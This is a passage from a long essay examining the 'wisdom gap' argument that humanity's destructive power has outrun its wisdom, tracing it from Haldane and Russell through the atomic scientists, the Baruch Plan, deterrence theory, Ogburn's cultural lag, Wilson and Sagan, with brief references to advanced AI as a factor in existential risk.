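# The wisdom gap: the argument that humanity's power has outrun its wisdom

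## What the argument claims

The wisdom gap is the claimed difference between humanity's power to cause large-scale harm and its ability to use that power well. Proponents argue that the power has grown much faster than the ability, and that this mismatch now endangers the survival of the species. Scientists, popes, presidents and philosophers have made versions of this argument since the Second World War. The worry is older. Geoff Mulgan, a British writer on public policy, told Anja Kaspersen in *Cuando la ciencia se encuentra con el poder, con Geoff Mulgan* that people have talked about it for 100 or 150 years.

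The best-known modern statement of the argument is *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. He describes human history as a growth in power. Individual humans were unremarkable, but they cooperated and passed small improvements on to their children, so knowledge accumulated over thousands of generations. Farming, the scientific method and fossil fuels each sped up this process. Wisdom, Ord writes, has grown "only falteringly, if at all", and humanity lacks the maturity, coordination and foresight to avoid mistakes from which it could never recover. He summarized the argument in the title of a talk, *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure That We Don't* (2020). He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. He thinks the situation can last no more than a few centuries before people either reduce the risk and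 keep it low or suffer a catastrophe.

In the talk, Ord loosely calls the growth of power "exponential". He offers no index of power that could be plotted, and in the book he describes nuclear weapons as a "discontinuous change", which is a jump rather than steady compounding. The argument depends only on power having risen by a very large amount in a short time, whatever the shape of the growth.

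"Power" here means the ability to change the world on a large scale, including the ability to destroy. Civilizational wisdom is humanity's collective ability to choose good ends, foresee consequences and act together on what it foresees. Humanity could lack this wisdom even if its individual members were sensible, which is why Ord describes prudence and patience as virtues that a civilization can have or lack.

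Others use the label "wisdom gap" more broadly. In Life Itself's *Bridging the Wisdom Gap* (2020), a short proposal for a research programme on wisdom, Mulgan and Rufus Pollock use it for the gap between the complexity of modern societies and people's capacity to manage it. Their examples include climate change, mental health and food choices. Tristan Harris, a technology ethicist and co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, means something similar. The Center's *The Wisdom Gap*, adapted from one of his talks, adds a mechanism that Ord's statement lacks. Harris argues that technology makes the world's problems more entangled while weakening people's ability to think about them, through products that exploit the limits of attention and the need for social approval. If he is right, some kinds of power directly reduce wisdom, so the two trends are not independent. He supports this with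 examples, such as fake images in wartime, but no measurements.

### Existential risk and the year 1945

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. According to Ord, the philosopher Nick Bostrom widened the idea in 2002 from extinction alone to include such losses. A collapse of civilization from which nobody could rebuild would count, as would a global tyranny that used surveillance to make itself permanent. A dark age that ended after five hundred years would not count, however horrible it was.

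The permanence of a catastrophe matters to the argument as much as its scale. Societies mostly learn to handle danger by suffering it, as when a city burns and the survivors rewrite the building code. Nobody can learn this way from a catastrophe that leaves no survivors or allows no recovery. Protection against existential risk therefore has to work in advance, which is why Ord puts so much weight on foresight.

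Some existential risks are natural, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Others are anthropogenic (caused by human activity), such as nuclear war, extreme climate change, engineered pandemics and AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that climate risk was falling and that the risk of nuclear war had increased. He argues that the natural risks are small. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards carried even a 1 per cent chance of extinction per century, the chance of surviving all 2,000 would be 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. The true risk per century is therefore almost certainly well below 1 per cent. There is no such record for anthropogenic risks because the technologies are too new. Ord told Andy Fitch in an interview about *The Precipice* that there have not been enough generations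 of technological progress for anyone to know what a once-a-century disaster looks like.

Most writers who date the change choose 1945. Ord argues that with the first atomic bomb, the threat humanity posed to itself exceeded the threat from nature for the first time. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima did as much damage as thousands of ordinary bombs. Within six years, engineers had built a thermonuclear bomb with more energy, by Ord's account, than all the explosives used in the Second World War.

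It makes more sense to read 1945 as the year a route to self-destruction opened than as the year humanity became able to destroy itself. The handful of bombs that existed then could not have ended humanity, and Ord grants that nobody is sure whether a full nuclear war could do so today. Nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities rises above the rain clouds, blocks the sun and ruins harvests for years, became the main concern only in the 1980s.

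The argument also doesn't require that 1945 began a uniquely decisive period. In *When and What Is the “Hinge of History”?*, Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025) examined six existing definitions of such a period, added one of their own, and found that none fully met their three criteria. Their doubts apply to Ord's claim that people now live in the most important era of human history, but not to the claim that humanity has crossed a threshold of power, which could be true even if more decisive centuries lie ahead.

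### Five premises

The argument breaks into five steps, the last of which is really its conclusion.

1. Humanity's power to destroy has grown fast.
2. Its wisdom has grown more slowly.
3. The gap between the two raises the risk of catastrophe.
4. Advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work, widens the gap.
5. So people should advance wisdom ahead of power.

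Premises 1 and 2 are historical claims. Premise 3 is the causal claim that the lag does harm, which comparing growth rates cannot establish. Premise 4 is a forecast. Premise 5 is practical, and the other four are not enough to support it. It also requires that people know how to advance wisdom on purpose and that the attempt is worth the effort. Mulgan and Pollock, who want to make the attempt, admit that there is no strong sense yet of what wisdom is. The rest of the argument does not depend on premise 4. Nuclear weapons alone were enough to prompt the argument, and AI makes it more urgent.

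A critic can reject the argument at any step. Someone might grant that destructive power has soared but deny that wisdom has lagged behind it. Ord himself gives evidence for this view in his first chapter. He writes that people in recent centuries came to recognise the rights of women, children, the poor, foreigners and minorities, and turned markedly away from violence as a morally acceptable part of society. Concern for the environment and for animals became part of ordinary morality within the last sixty years. Ord calls this progress painfully slow, but a reader more impressed by the same history could say that moral understanding has kept up rather well.

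Someone might also accept that wisdom lags behind power but deny that the lag is dangerous. Nuclear war is in nobody's interest, so perhaps leaders will always back away from it out of fear, however foolish they are in other respects. Ord answers this objection with the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962 the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59, out of radio contact and with American depth charges exploding around him, ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer consented. On any of the other three submarines in the group, that would have been enough, but B-59 happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, and he refused. Kennedy and Khrushchev were both trying hard to avoid a war, so the case is strong evidence that fear at the top is not enough. It is less clear how much of the danger came from a lack of wisdom and how much from broken ventilation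 and bad luck, and premise 3 needs an answer to that question.

A person could also accept that the gap is real and dangerous but think that AI will narrow it. Harris is not optimistic about AI, but he told Sara Frueh (2023), in *The Complexity of Technology’s Consequences Is Going Up Exponentially*, that language models could find the points on which polarised groups agree and draft policies that several of them would accept. He said that Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, was already building GPT-4 into a public consultation system for that purpose. If tools like this work at scale, AI adds to wisdom as well as to power, and whether premise 4 holds depends on which it increases faster.

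The last step can also be rejected. In the same interview, Harris named two ways to bring power and wisdom back into line: slowing the technology down, as the signatories of the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" wanted, or speeding up governance. Someone who thinks that institutions and moral habits can't be hurried would choose to slow the technology down and expect nothing from programmes to cultivate wisdom. Whether this amounts to denying premise 5 depends on how one reads "ahead", since a pause helps wisdom arrive before power but involves no effort to produce it.

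### Why Ord does not want technology to stop

Ord says he is not arguing against technology. By his figures, 19 people in 20 lived on less than the equivalent of two dollars a day before the Industrial Revolution, and one in ten does now. Average life expectancy was between 20 and 30 years for most of the time since farming began and has reached 72. He also argues that without technology, an asteroid or some other natural disaster would eventually destroy humanity. He sees the problem as a lack of wisdom more than an excess of technology. The remedy he described to Fitch is a more mature humanity that would put as much time and talent into governing new technologies as it now puts into developing them.

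In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord argues that speeding up progress can make humanity's future worse. He imagines that every kind of progress, moral as well as technical, jumps forward by one year. Let q(t) stand for quality of life in year t, rising over time, and let humanity's history end in year T. The total without the jump is q(1) + q(2) + … + q(T). If something external sets the end date, such as the sun burning out, the jump leaves T where it was, and the total becomes q(2) + … + q(T+1). Humanity loses a year at today's quality and gains a far better one at the end. But if progress itself brings the end, say through an invention that kills everyone soon after its discovery, the end also comes a year earlier. The total is then q(2) + … + q(T), so humanity loses a year at today's quality without gaining one at the end.

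Ord does not say which case is the real one, and he insists that he is not calling progress bad. But he argues that if advancing everything together would be harmful and advancing some parts would be good, advancing the remaining parts would be worse still. That might be a reason to speed up moral and institutional progress, and perhaps even to delay technological, economic and scientific progress. This goes well beyond the book, where he asks for better governance but never for a delay across the board.

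### Falling, slow, or not enough

Writers on the gap often treat three different claims about what has happened to wisdom as one, and premise 2 is only as strong as the claim it relies on.

The boldest claim is that wisdom is falling. In his 1964 Nobel lecture, quoted in Life Itself's *Wisdom Gap*, Martin Luther King said, "The richer we have become materially, the poorer we have become morally and spiritually." Mulgan and Pollock also allow for this possibility in a note to their chart of the gap. The claim is hard to defend because it requires some earlier generation to have been wiser, and the obvious candidates kept slaves or denied women the vote.

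A milder claim is that wisdom is growing, but too slowly. In Isaac Asimov's words, "science gathers knowledge faster than society gathers wisdom." Ord's phrase "only falteringly, if at all" leaves open whether wisdom is growing, and the "if at all" is hard to reconcile with the moral progress he describes a few pages later. A deeper problem is that comparing the two speeds requires a common scale, and nobody has one for knowledge and wisdom. Mulgan and Pollock draw complexity and wisdom as two curves on the same chart, but the gap between the curves could disappear if wisdom were measured in different units.

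The remaining claim is that wisdom is rising but the amount humanity needs is rising faster, which avoids both difficulties. "The greater power we have, the more we need coherence," the physicist David Bohm said, and by coherence he meant a way of thinking that produces the results people intend. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote that a partial view of human purposes used to be fairly harmless because people lacked the technical means to do much damage with it. A desperate captain in 1862 could at worst have sunk a ship or two, while a captain no more foolish could have started a nuclear war in 1962. Sagan made the same point in the passage Ord quotes, about powers that demand an unprecedented degree of foresight.

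On this reading, the gap is between the wisdom humanity has and the wisdom it would need to keep the risk of catastrophe low for a long time. This compares wisdom with wisdom, so the problem of units disappears. All the moral progress in Ord's first chapter can also be real without closing the gap. This reading is therefore the strongest version of premise 2 and the one to test.

The argument becomes impossible to refute if "the wisdom required" just means whatever would have prevented the latest disaster or near miss. The requirement has to be specific and fixed in advance. For nuclear weapons, one reasonable requirement is that governments control the people who hold the weapons. The Soviet Union fell short of this in October 1962, when one of its generals shot down an American U-2 against Khrushchev's explicit orders. We can then check whether the nuclear states did better in any later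 year.

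## Nuclear-era warnings that thinking had not caught up with the bomb

The worry that science would outrun its users is older than the bomb. Twenty-two years before Hiroshima, the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane and the philosopher Bertrand Russell disagreed in public about whether growing power would force people to become better. Much of what scientists and philosophers wrote on the subject after 1945 returns to the same question.

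### Haldane and Russell, 1923–24

Haldane read his paper to the Heretics, a Cambridge discussion society, in February 1923. He began with two memories. In the first, from a battle in 1915, the shell-bursts looked like the real combatants and the few visible men like their servants. In the second, guests at a dance in India looked up at a new star. Haldane wondered whether the inhabitants of some distant world had blown it up with "a too successful experiment in induced radio-activity".

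In the printed version of *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future*, Haldane (1924) answered the objection that people armed with science are like a baby with a box of matches. He argued that idealists had called for an end to war for centuries, but nobody had listened while any alternative remained. Chemists and engineers had then made war so destructive that governments were forced to form the League of Nations. He drew from this the general rule that applied science magnifies injustices until ordinary people find them unbearable and end them.

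He also thought that morality has to change with power. Most virtues are a matter of degree, so a change in the scale of what people can do turns some good actions into bad ones. In his examples, patriotism was admirable until armaments improved, and calm resignation in an epidemic was a religious virtue until people understood hygiene. He said there was hope for the future only if people could adjust their morals to their powers.

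In *Icarus or The Future of Science*, Russell (1924) replied that science changes what people can do without changing what they want. He explained the danger by comparing people to dogs. Wolves have trouble finding food, so they need a very insistent hunger. Dogs inherited that hunger but get regular meals, and they overeat if their owners let them. Russell thought the human instincts for power and rivalry were similarly unsuited to industrial society: "Over-eating is not a serious danger, but over-fighting is."

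Russell also asked whose wants science serves. Railways, telegraphs and cheap newspapers let a central government command and persuade people it could once barely reach. Organization had therefore grown to the size of the nation but no further, because the people who ran nations and big businesses would rather beat their rivals than combine with them. Russell compared them to football teams, which could score many more goals by taking turns to kick the ball into each net, but don't want to. Science gave these groups more power to do what they already intended, and Russell judged their intentions mostly bad.

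Russell thought the obvious remedy, making people kinder, was circular. If physiologists discovered an injection that produced benevolence, he argued, they would give it to the world's rulers only if they were already benevolent themselves. Otherwise they would make their fortunes by injecting recruits with military ferocity. This is a problem for anyone trying to advance wisdom deliberately, because the people running the programme need some of the wisdom it is meant to supply.

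Both men wanted a world government. Haldane expected revulsion against war to bring it about, perhaps after "another world-war or two". Russell expected one group, perhaps the United States, to impose it by force. He closed by wondering whether the collapse of civilization might be preferable to that.

They differed most over whether people would learn from disaster. Haldane admitted that another war might make a world order impossible, but he thought people would then get a second chance after a couple of thousand years, a period he called negligible to a geologist. That requires survivors, so his argument does not cover the existential catastrophes that worry Ord. The Second World War gives him some support on lesser disasters, since it led to the United Nations, though not to a world state. A dog's owner can ration its food, but Russell's comparison leaves open who would ration fighting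 among people, which is why so much of his essay depends on a world government.

*Daedalus and Icarus Revisited*, in The New Atlantis, raises a different objection to Haldane. If morality merely adapts to whatever science makes possible, people have no fixed standard by which to call the adaptation progress. Haldane's "injustice" would then mean only what his own generation happened to find intolerable.

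### What the atomic scientists and their contemporaries thought was lagging

Seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago wrote the first of the atomic warnings while the bomb was still secret. On 11 June 1945, in *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) told the American government that science had often supplied a defence against the weapons it created but could not promise one this time. Protection could "only come from the political organization of the world". They argued that only a lack of mutual trust, not foolishness, could prevent an international agreement, because every great power would shudder at the prospect of losing its cities. They urged the government to reveal the bomb by demonstrating it in a desert or on a barren island, because a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that an agreement needed.

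The Franck Report of June 1945 estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American lead, a good forecast given that the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The report was too cautious about the technology. It expected a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT within ten years, and the first test reached about that yield five weeks later.

Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review of Literature*, wrote his response to Hiroshima on the night the bombing was announced. Cousins (1945), in *Modern Man Is Obsolete*, came close to the modern phrase when he described gaps "between cosmic gadgets and human wisdom, between intellect and conscience". He thought humans, as the most adaptable of animals, could close these gaps and probably would have done so in the normal course of things, given time. But decision and execution in war were becoming almost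 simultaneous, so people no longer had that time. He thought they lacked the will to change and that fear might supply it, so he wanted the full danger kept in front of the public. The historian Jason Dawsey, in the National WWII Museum's *From Hiroshima to Human Extinction*, credits the essay and the book that grew out of it with millions of readers.

Albert Einstein made the most famous of these warnings in May 1946, in a telegram asking several hundred prominent Americans for $200,000 for a public education campaign. He sent it on behalf of the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which he chaired. The New York Times report of 25 May, reproduced in Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 25. maj 1946*, quotes him as writing that the "unleashed power of the atom has changed everything save our modes of thinking". People were therefore drifting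 toward catastrophe, he wrote, and the campaign would teach them that "a new type of thinking is essential". WIST, an online collection of quotations, suggests that this may be the origin of several unsourced sayings attributed to him, such as the one that problems cannot be solved at the level of thinking that created them.

The telegram does not explain what the new thinking would be, and many people wrote to ask. Einstein answered in *The Real Problem Is in the Hearts of Men*, an interview with Michael Amrine published that June. He said that armies could once protect a nation's life and culture to some extent, but rockets and atomic bombs had left every city open to surprise attack, and scientists knew of no promising defence. Nations therefore had to give up military competition and accept a world authority, and eventually a world state. Nobody could prepare for war and for a world community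 at the same time. In his view, the outdated habit of mind was the belief that national armaments bring national safety. He thought the change had to start with ordinary citizens, in "the village square", because diplomats could go only as far as the public allowed.

General Omar Bradley, then Chief of Staff of the US Army, thought the failure was one of conscience. In his *Armistice Day Address*, Bradley (1948) told the Boston Chamber of Commerce that humanity had grasped the mystery of the atom and rejected the Sermon on the Mount. "Ours is a world of nuclear giants and ethical infants," he said. His authority as a soldier made the passage famous, but it doesn't explain how humanity could mature ethically. The Spectator (1948) printed it three weeks later, remarked that people had said something like this rather often before, and asked, "Where is the answer, where the way out?" Bradley's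 own proposals were that Americans stay armed, keep talking and make democracy work at home, and he put most of the blame for the danger on the Soviet Union.

Russell returned to the subject in lectures at Ruskin College, Oxford, and in the book based on them, *The Impact of Science on Society* (Russell 1953; British edition 1952). He described a race between human skill as to means and human folly as to ends, and argued that if people are foolish enough about their ends, every increase in skill makes matters worse. *Icarus* already contains that thought, but Russell now added that humanity had survived so long because it was ignorant and incompetent, so the same folly that earlier generations had lived through could now be fatal. In Russell's version of premise 2, therefore, wisdom, by which he meant above all a sound choice of ends, may be growing but falls short of what people now need.

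In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Russell drafted a statement in response, which Einstein signed days before he died. Russell released it in London in July 1955 with the signatures of nine other scientists. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto repeats the demand for new thinking more precisely. Its signatories wrote that people had to stop asking what steps would bring victory to the side they preferred, because no such steps existed any longer, and ask instead how to prevent a war that would be disastrous for everyone.

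The Russell-Einstein Manifesto gave two reasons why thinking had not caught up with the bomb. People were attached to national sovereignty, and the word "mankind" was too vague to make them feel that their own children were in danger. The manifesto also argued that a ban on the weapons would not be enough. If war broke out, both sides would start making hydrogen bombs whatever they had promised, since a side that kept its promise would lose to one that did not. The manifesto therefore asked governments to renounce war itself, with an agreement on nuclear weapons as a useful first step.

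The German philosopher Günther Anders made the failure of imagination his main theme in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Man", 1956). He described a "Promethean gap" between what people can make and what they can imagine. He argued that people can produce almost without limit, but their imagination is far more limited, and their capacity to feel is more limited still. A person can mourn one victim and perhaps picture ten, but a hundred thousand dead are only a number. Someone can therefore help to kill a city's people without malice and without really grasping what they are doing.

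Anders thought people were blind to the possibility of an apocalypse because their imagination and feeling had fallen behind what they could do, and that facts alone would not cure them. Einstein's campaign aimed to bring the facts to the public, whereas Anders wanted people to stretch their imagination and feeling through practice until the gap narrowed. He gave no evidence that such training works. He also left open whether people need to feel the scale of a disaster to avoid it. A government may, for example, refrain from starting a nuclear war because it expects to lose its own cities.

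### World government and the Baruch Plan

Anders put changing people ahead of changing institutions. Bradley trusted mainly in American strength, though he too thought that giving up some sovereignty was a small sacrifice for control of the atom. The others wanted an authority above the nation. Cousins made the simplest case for one. No power had ever kept a new weapon to itself, he argued, so other countries would soon have the bomb. Once several had it, only an authority over all of them could police it. He wrote that sovereignty had been an anomaly even before Hiroshima and was now the greatest obsolescence of all.

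Franck and colleagues had asked for something narrower, a specific agreement against a nuclear arms race, which they thought could work without a world authority if it came with real inspection. They suggested that an international board could ration uranium ore so that no country had enough to make a bomb, which would also rule out nuclear power stations. Or the board could allow unlimited production but account for every pound of uranium and require countries to "denature" the purified material by mixing it with other isotopes that made it useless for weapons.

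The American government took up this narrower idea. In March 1946 a group under Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, completed its *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The group proposed that an international agency should itself run the activities that were dangerous to security, such as uranium mining and the production of bomb material, and leave other research as free as possible. This would make cheating easier to recognize. Under a system of inspection alone, inspectors would have to judge whether a country's uranium plant was meant for bombs or for electricity. If only the agency could own such a plant, any plant in national hands would be a violation. The group conceded that sharing knowledge with the agency would speed up the loss of the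 American monopoly, but argued that this loss was inevitable.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his delegate, presented an amended version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishment for violators and insisted that no member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working. Within a week, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that states instead ban the weapons and destroy the existing ones first, then settle the controls.

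Each plan's order of steps left one side exposed. Baruch's plan would have had the Soviet Union open its territory and forgo its own bomb while the United States still had a stockpile. Gromyko's would have had the United States destroy its stockpile with no means of checking whether Soviet scientists were building a bomb. Meanwhile, the United States exploded two bombs at Bikini that July, and Soviet scientists continued a crash bomb programme that Stalin had ordered the previous August. At the end of December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, and it went no further.

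Bradley told his Boston audience that the American offer proved peaceful intentions and that the other side had declined it because it preferred secrecy and "medieval sovereignty". Einstein was less sure of his own side. He praised the science in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report in his interview with Amrine, but said that plutonium would be easier to denature than "the evil spirit of man". He also thought the United States had sometimes used its majority at the United Nations to outvote the Russians when they were right. He saw negotiating while keeping the threat of military power as an old method in a changed world.

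The two governments trusted each other so little that it was not foolish for either to refuse to go first, and Stalin may not have accepted any plan that left him without a bomb. Yet the result was the arms race that Franck and colleagues had predicted, and it made both countries less safe. This outcome fits the idea of civilizational wisdom as an ability to act together, which can be missing even when each party reasons well. It fits less well with Bradley's picture of moral infants, because kinder leaders would still have needed a way to check each other's mines and factories.

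### Deterrence as an answer to Einstein

In the same year as Einstein's telegram, the American strategist Bernard Brodie published *The Absolute Weapon*, a collection of essays that he edited and partly wrote. He argued that the chief purpose of armed forces, which had been to win wars, now had to be to avert them, and he could see almost no other useful purpose for them. If both sides could destroy each other's cities and neither could defend its own, no government could gain anything by attacking a country that was certain to be able to strike back. Brodie also saw that having more bombs than the enemy would stop mattering much. If 2,000 bombs are enough to wreck an enemy's economy, a country with 6,000 has little advantage over one with 2,000.

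The claim that nobody's thinking changed is false. At least one expert had answered the Manifesto's question nine years before its signatories asked it. Bradley expressed the same idea outside the university in 1948, when he told Boston businessmen, "The way to win an atomic war is to make certain it never starts."

Franck and colleagues had already rejected deterrence. They argued that an enemy who feared falling behind might strike first, and that he could hide bombs in American cities and leave little to retaliate with. Strategists came to take this objection seriously. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), Albert Wohlstetter of the RAND Corporation argued that deterrence was far from automatic, since a force that an enemy could destroy on the ground invited attack. The answer was a force that could survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines. In *Strategy and Arms Control*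 (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin went further and argued that enemies share an interest in making war less likely, less destructive and less expensive to prepare for, and can cooperate to that end while remaining enemies. A direct line between Washington and Moscow and a partial ban on nuclear tests followed in 1963, and in 1972 the two countries agreed to limit missiles and missile defences. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Modern Man is Obsolete* (2017), Cousins chaired SANE, a citizens' group whose pressure helped to produce the test ban.

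Whether this was the new thinking Einstein wanted depends on which of his demands one considers central. He wanted people to see that a great war could no longer serve any nation's purposes, which strategists and many governments came to accept. He also wanted people to stop relying on national weapons for safety, but deterrence theorists concluded that even weapons no longer able to defend a country could still protect it by threatening others. Finally, he wanted nations to submit to a binding authority. Under arms control, they did so only in small, voluntary steps from which they could withdraw. Arms control is also an attempt to prepare for war and peace at once, which he thought impossible.

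Einstein's defenders can point out that governments did not follow Brodie's reasoning either. By his arithmetic a few thousand bombs would have been enough, but the American stockpile passed 31,000 in 1967. Defenders of deterrence can point out that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. They can also say that world government was never available, and that a modest change rival governments would accept was worth more than a complete one they would reject. These are strong replies to the charge that nobody adapted, but weaker ones to the worry behind it. Brodie's argument applies to a government that weighs the consequences before it attacks, and the captain of B-59 was out of contact with his government.

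Deterrence may even rely on the gap that Anders described. A threat to destroy cities is credible only if crews will carry it out when ordered, which is easier for people who do not picture the victims. The Manifesto's signatories had hoped that people would come to feel the danger to "mankind" as a danger to their own families, but deterrence requires only that each side fear for its own people.

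## Where the lag is said to lie: instincts, institutions or moral character

Bradley thought that conscience had not kept pace with nuclear weapons, while Einstein blamed the habit of relying on national armaments. The disagreement matters because the remedy depends on the cause. Legislators could fix a lag in the law by acting faster, but speeding up a change in human instincts would require altering human biology, as two philosophers have proposed.

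### Late laws and customs

The American sociologist William Ogburn worked out the idea of a lag in *Social Change* (1922), a year before Haldane spoke in Cambridge. He distinguished material culture, a society's stock of houses, machines and other objects, from adaptive culture, the customs, beliefs and laws by which people adjust to those objects. He argued that in modern times the objects usually change first, because each invention makes others possible, while the customs that suited the old objects persist for years or decades, a delay he called cultural lag.

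Industrial accidents were his main test. When people worked with hand tools, injuries were few, and the common law of negligence dealt with them tolerably well. A court looked for the person at fault, such as the owner of a loose bull, and made him pay. Powered machines injured far more people, and from about 1840 American courts accepted defences that left an injured worker little chance of winning. An employer could argue that the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, had been careless, or had been hurt through a fellow employee's fault. When New York's labor department later investigated 902 accidents, it found that 44 per cent of the injured had received nothing, not even their medical expenses. Workers' compensation laws gave the injured a set payment regardless of fault, partly at the industry's expense.

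Ogburn then dated both ends of the lag. No American state had a general compensation law in force before 1910, and 42 of the 48 had one by the end of 1921, so he put the adjustment at about 1915. He had no early accident statistics, so he had to estimate the start. About 3.5 million men worked in industry, trade and transport in 1870. At the 1913 death rate of roughly one per thousand a year, 3,500 of them would have died in 1870, and injuries would have disabled about 100,000 more for at least four weeks. He judged that the country had needed a law by some point between 1850 and 1870, which makes the lag about half a century.

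Ogburn blamed the delay on several things, including legislatures that met only every two years and people's attachment to old rules as morally right. He also pointed to a conflict of interest, since workers felt the need for the law but the whole society had to pass it, including the people who would pay. Ignorance does not explain the delay, because Germany had a compensation scheme by 1884. Ogburn's explanation differs from the view that humanity has not yet thought hard enough.

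The remedy is to shorten the delay, and sometimes to invent new institutions the way people invent machines. But according to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, Ogburn's theory implies that new lags will appear as old ones close, for as long as technology keeps changing.

Anyone who calls a law late must know what the right law was and when it should have been passed. Ogburn's starting date depends on his view that it was unjust for workers to bear the whole cost of accidents. A mill owner in 1870 could have replied that the old law was well adapted because it protected young industries from ruinous claims. Ogburn thought industry could have borne the cost at least as well as the workers. That is probably true, but it is a judgement about fairness, which no measurement of lag can settle. He partly conceded this, writing that whether an adjustment has become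 less satisfactory is often "a matter of argument and opinion". According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of how the idea of lag was received, critics attacked it as subjective, but it remained popular because it let social scientists look impartial while they took sides. Later critics said much the same about the complaint that law lags behind technology.

The objection is weaker when the standard is survival. Ogburn needed readers to share his sense of fairness, but someone who says nuclear safeguards are late needs them to agree only that humanity should not destroy itself. People can still disagree about which safeguards are right, as supporters of world government and of deterrence did.

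### Old emotions

Ogburn also noticed that human biology was not speeding up along with everything else. According to the psychologist Floyd Allport's (1924) review of *Social Change*, which has the same title as the book, Ogburn asks in the last part whether culture has moved so fast that it now conflicts with an unchanging human nature. The best-known statement of that suspicion comes from the biologist E. O. Wilson.

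Robert Krulwich, moderating a discussion between Wilson and James Watson at Harvard on 9 September 2009, asked whether people would solve the crises of the next hundred years. "Yes, if we are honest and smart," Wilson answered, as Harvard Magazine reported. He then said the real problem was that "we have paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology." Quoted without his first answer, this remark sounds more pessimistic than he was.

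The mechanism resembles Russell's comparison with overfed dogs. Natural selection shaped human emotions among small bands of foragers, and the few thousand years since the first cities have been too short to change them much. Wilson gave his best example in a lecture the following April. According to Harvard Gazette's *'Settle down,' warns E.O. Wilson* (2010), he said that species were dying out at 1,000 times the natural rate because people had failed to master their urges and restrain their grasping for natural resources.

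His remedy, however, did not involve changing these urges. He proposed that all nations together make a one-time payment of a thousandth of their gross domestic product to protect rainforest and the places richest in species, which he thought would save half the species on the planet. He said the problem could be solved. In 2009 he had asked people to answer rationally where they come from, who they are and where they are going, and said humanity was on very thin ground until they did.

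Fixed emotions can explain why people keep getting into the same kinds of trouble, but not why some societies get out of it sooner than others. Germans and Americans had the same Paleolithic emotions in 1884, but only the Germans had workers' compensation. The phrase "medieval institutions" is also imprecise, because parliaments and universities have medieval roots but the United Nations is about as old as the atomic bomb.

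### Growing up

The astronomer Carl Sagan described the gap as a matter of maturity. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) wrote that people have become powerful "without becoming commensurately wise". He imagined intelligent creatures on many planets discovering the laws of nature and quickly gaining the power to save and take lives on a vast scale. Some set limits on what they may do and get safely through what he called the time of perils, while the others perish. Later writers turned that phrase into a hypothesis about risk. Sagan reasoned that if humanity has a distant future, people will have changed their institutions and themselves, because otherwise they would not have lasted.

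Sagan's evidence is mainly a list of dates. Chemists invented CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, in the 1920s and 1930s. Scientists found out in 1974 that CFCs attack the ozone layer, and a worldwide ban on production was taking effect fifteen years later. Nuclear weapons were invented in 1945, but scientists first understood what a nuclear war could do to the whole planet in 1983. In these cases, most of the delay came before scientists discovered the danger. But scientists began to worry about global warming in the 1960s, by Sagan's account, and emissions were still rising when he wrote. The word "immature" covers both ignorance and lack of restraint, though research mainly remedies ignorance.

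Sagan rejected giving up technology. He argued that envy and competition would soon bring it back, and that any elite strong enough to prevent that would abuse its power. Hunting and gathering would feed a few tens of millions of people at most, and they would be helpless against an asteroid. He wanted changes in government, industry and ethics, and also settlements on other worlds, so that no single disaster could kill everyone. But settling space also adds to humanity's power. Sagan knew that the technology was dangerous, since a society able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could push one towards it. He wondered whether a species that had made such a mess of one world should be trusted with others.

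In a footnote, Sagan wrote of a civilization that has "survived its adolescence". In 2012 Stanford Magazine printed a blunter comparison from a website on nuclear risk, which likened humanity to a 16-year-old with a new driving licence and a 500-horsepower Ferrari, who "will either mature rapidly or kill himself". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has since applied Sagan's version to advanced AI.

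The comparison makes the gap look temporary. If recklessness is a phase, then getting through the next century or two could be worth an enormous effort, because humanity would be safe afterward. Explanations based on slow legislatures or Paleolithic brains don't imply that the gap is temporary.

But people expect teenagers to calm down because they have seen many others do so, and because the brain matures on a rough schedule. Nobody has watched another species go through a comparable stage. Sagan's successful civilizations are imaginary, and he thought one possible explanation for our not having detected any others was that nearly all of them destroy themselves. A species has no normal course of growing up, so the passage of time alone is no reason to expect improvement. On Ogburn's account, humanity may never reach maturity because new lags may keep appearing. A teenager also has parents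 who can step in, and makes decisions as one person. The American and Soviet governments of 1946 were separate decision-makers that seemed wary and distrustful of each other more than reckless.

### Weak moral motives

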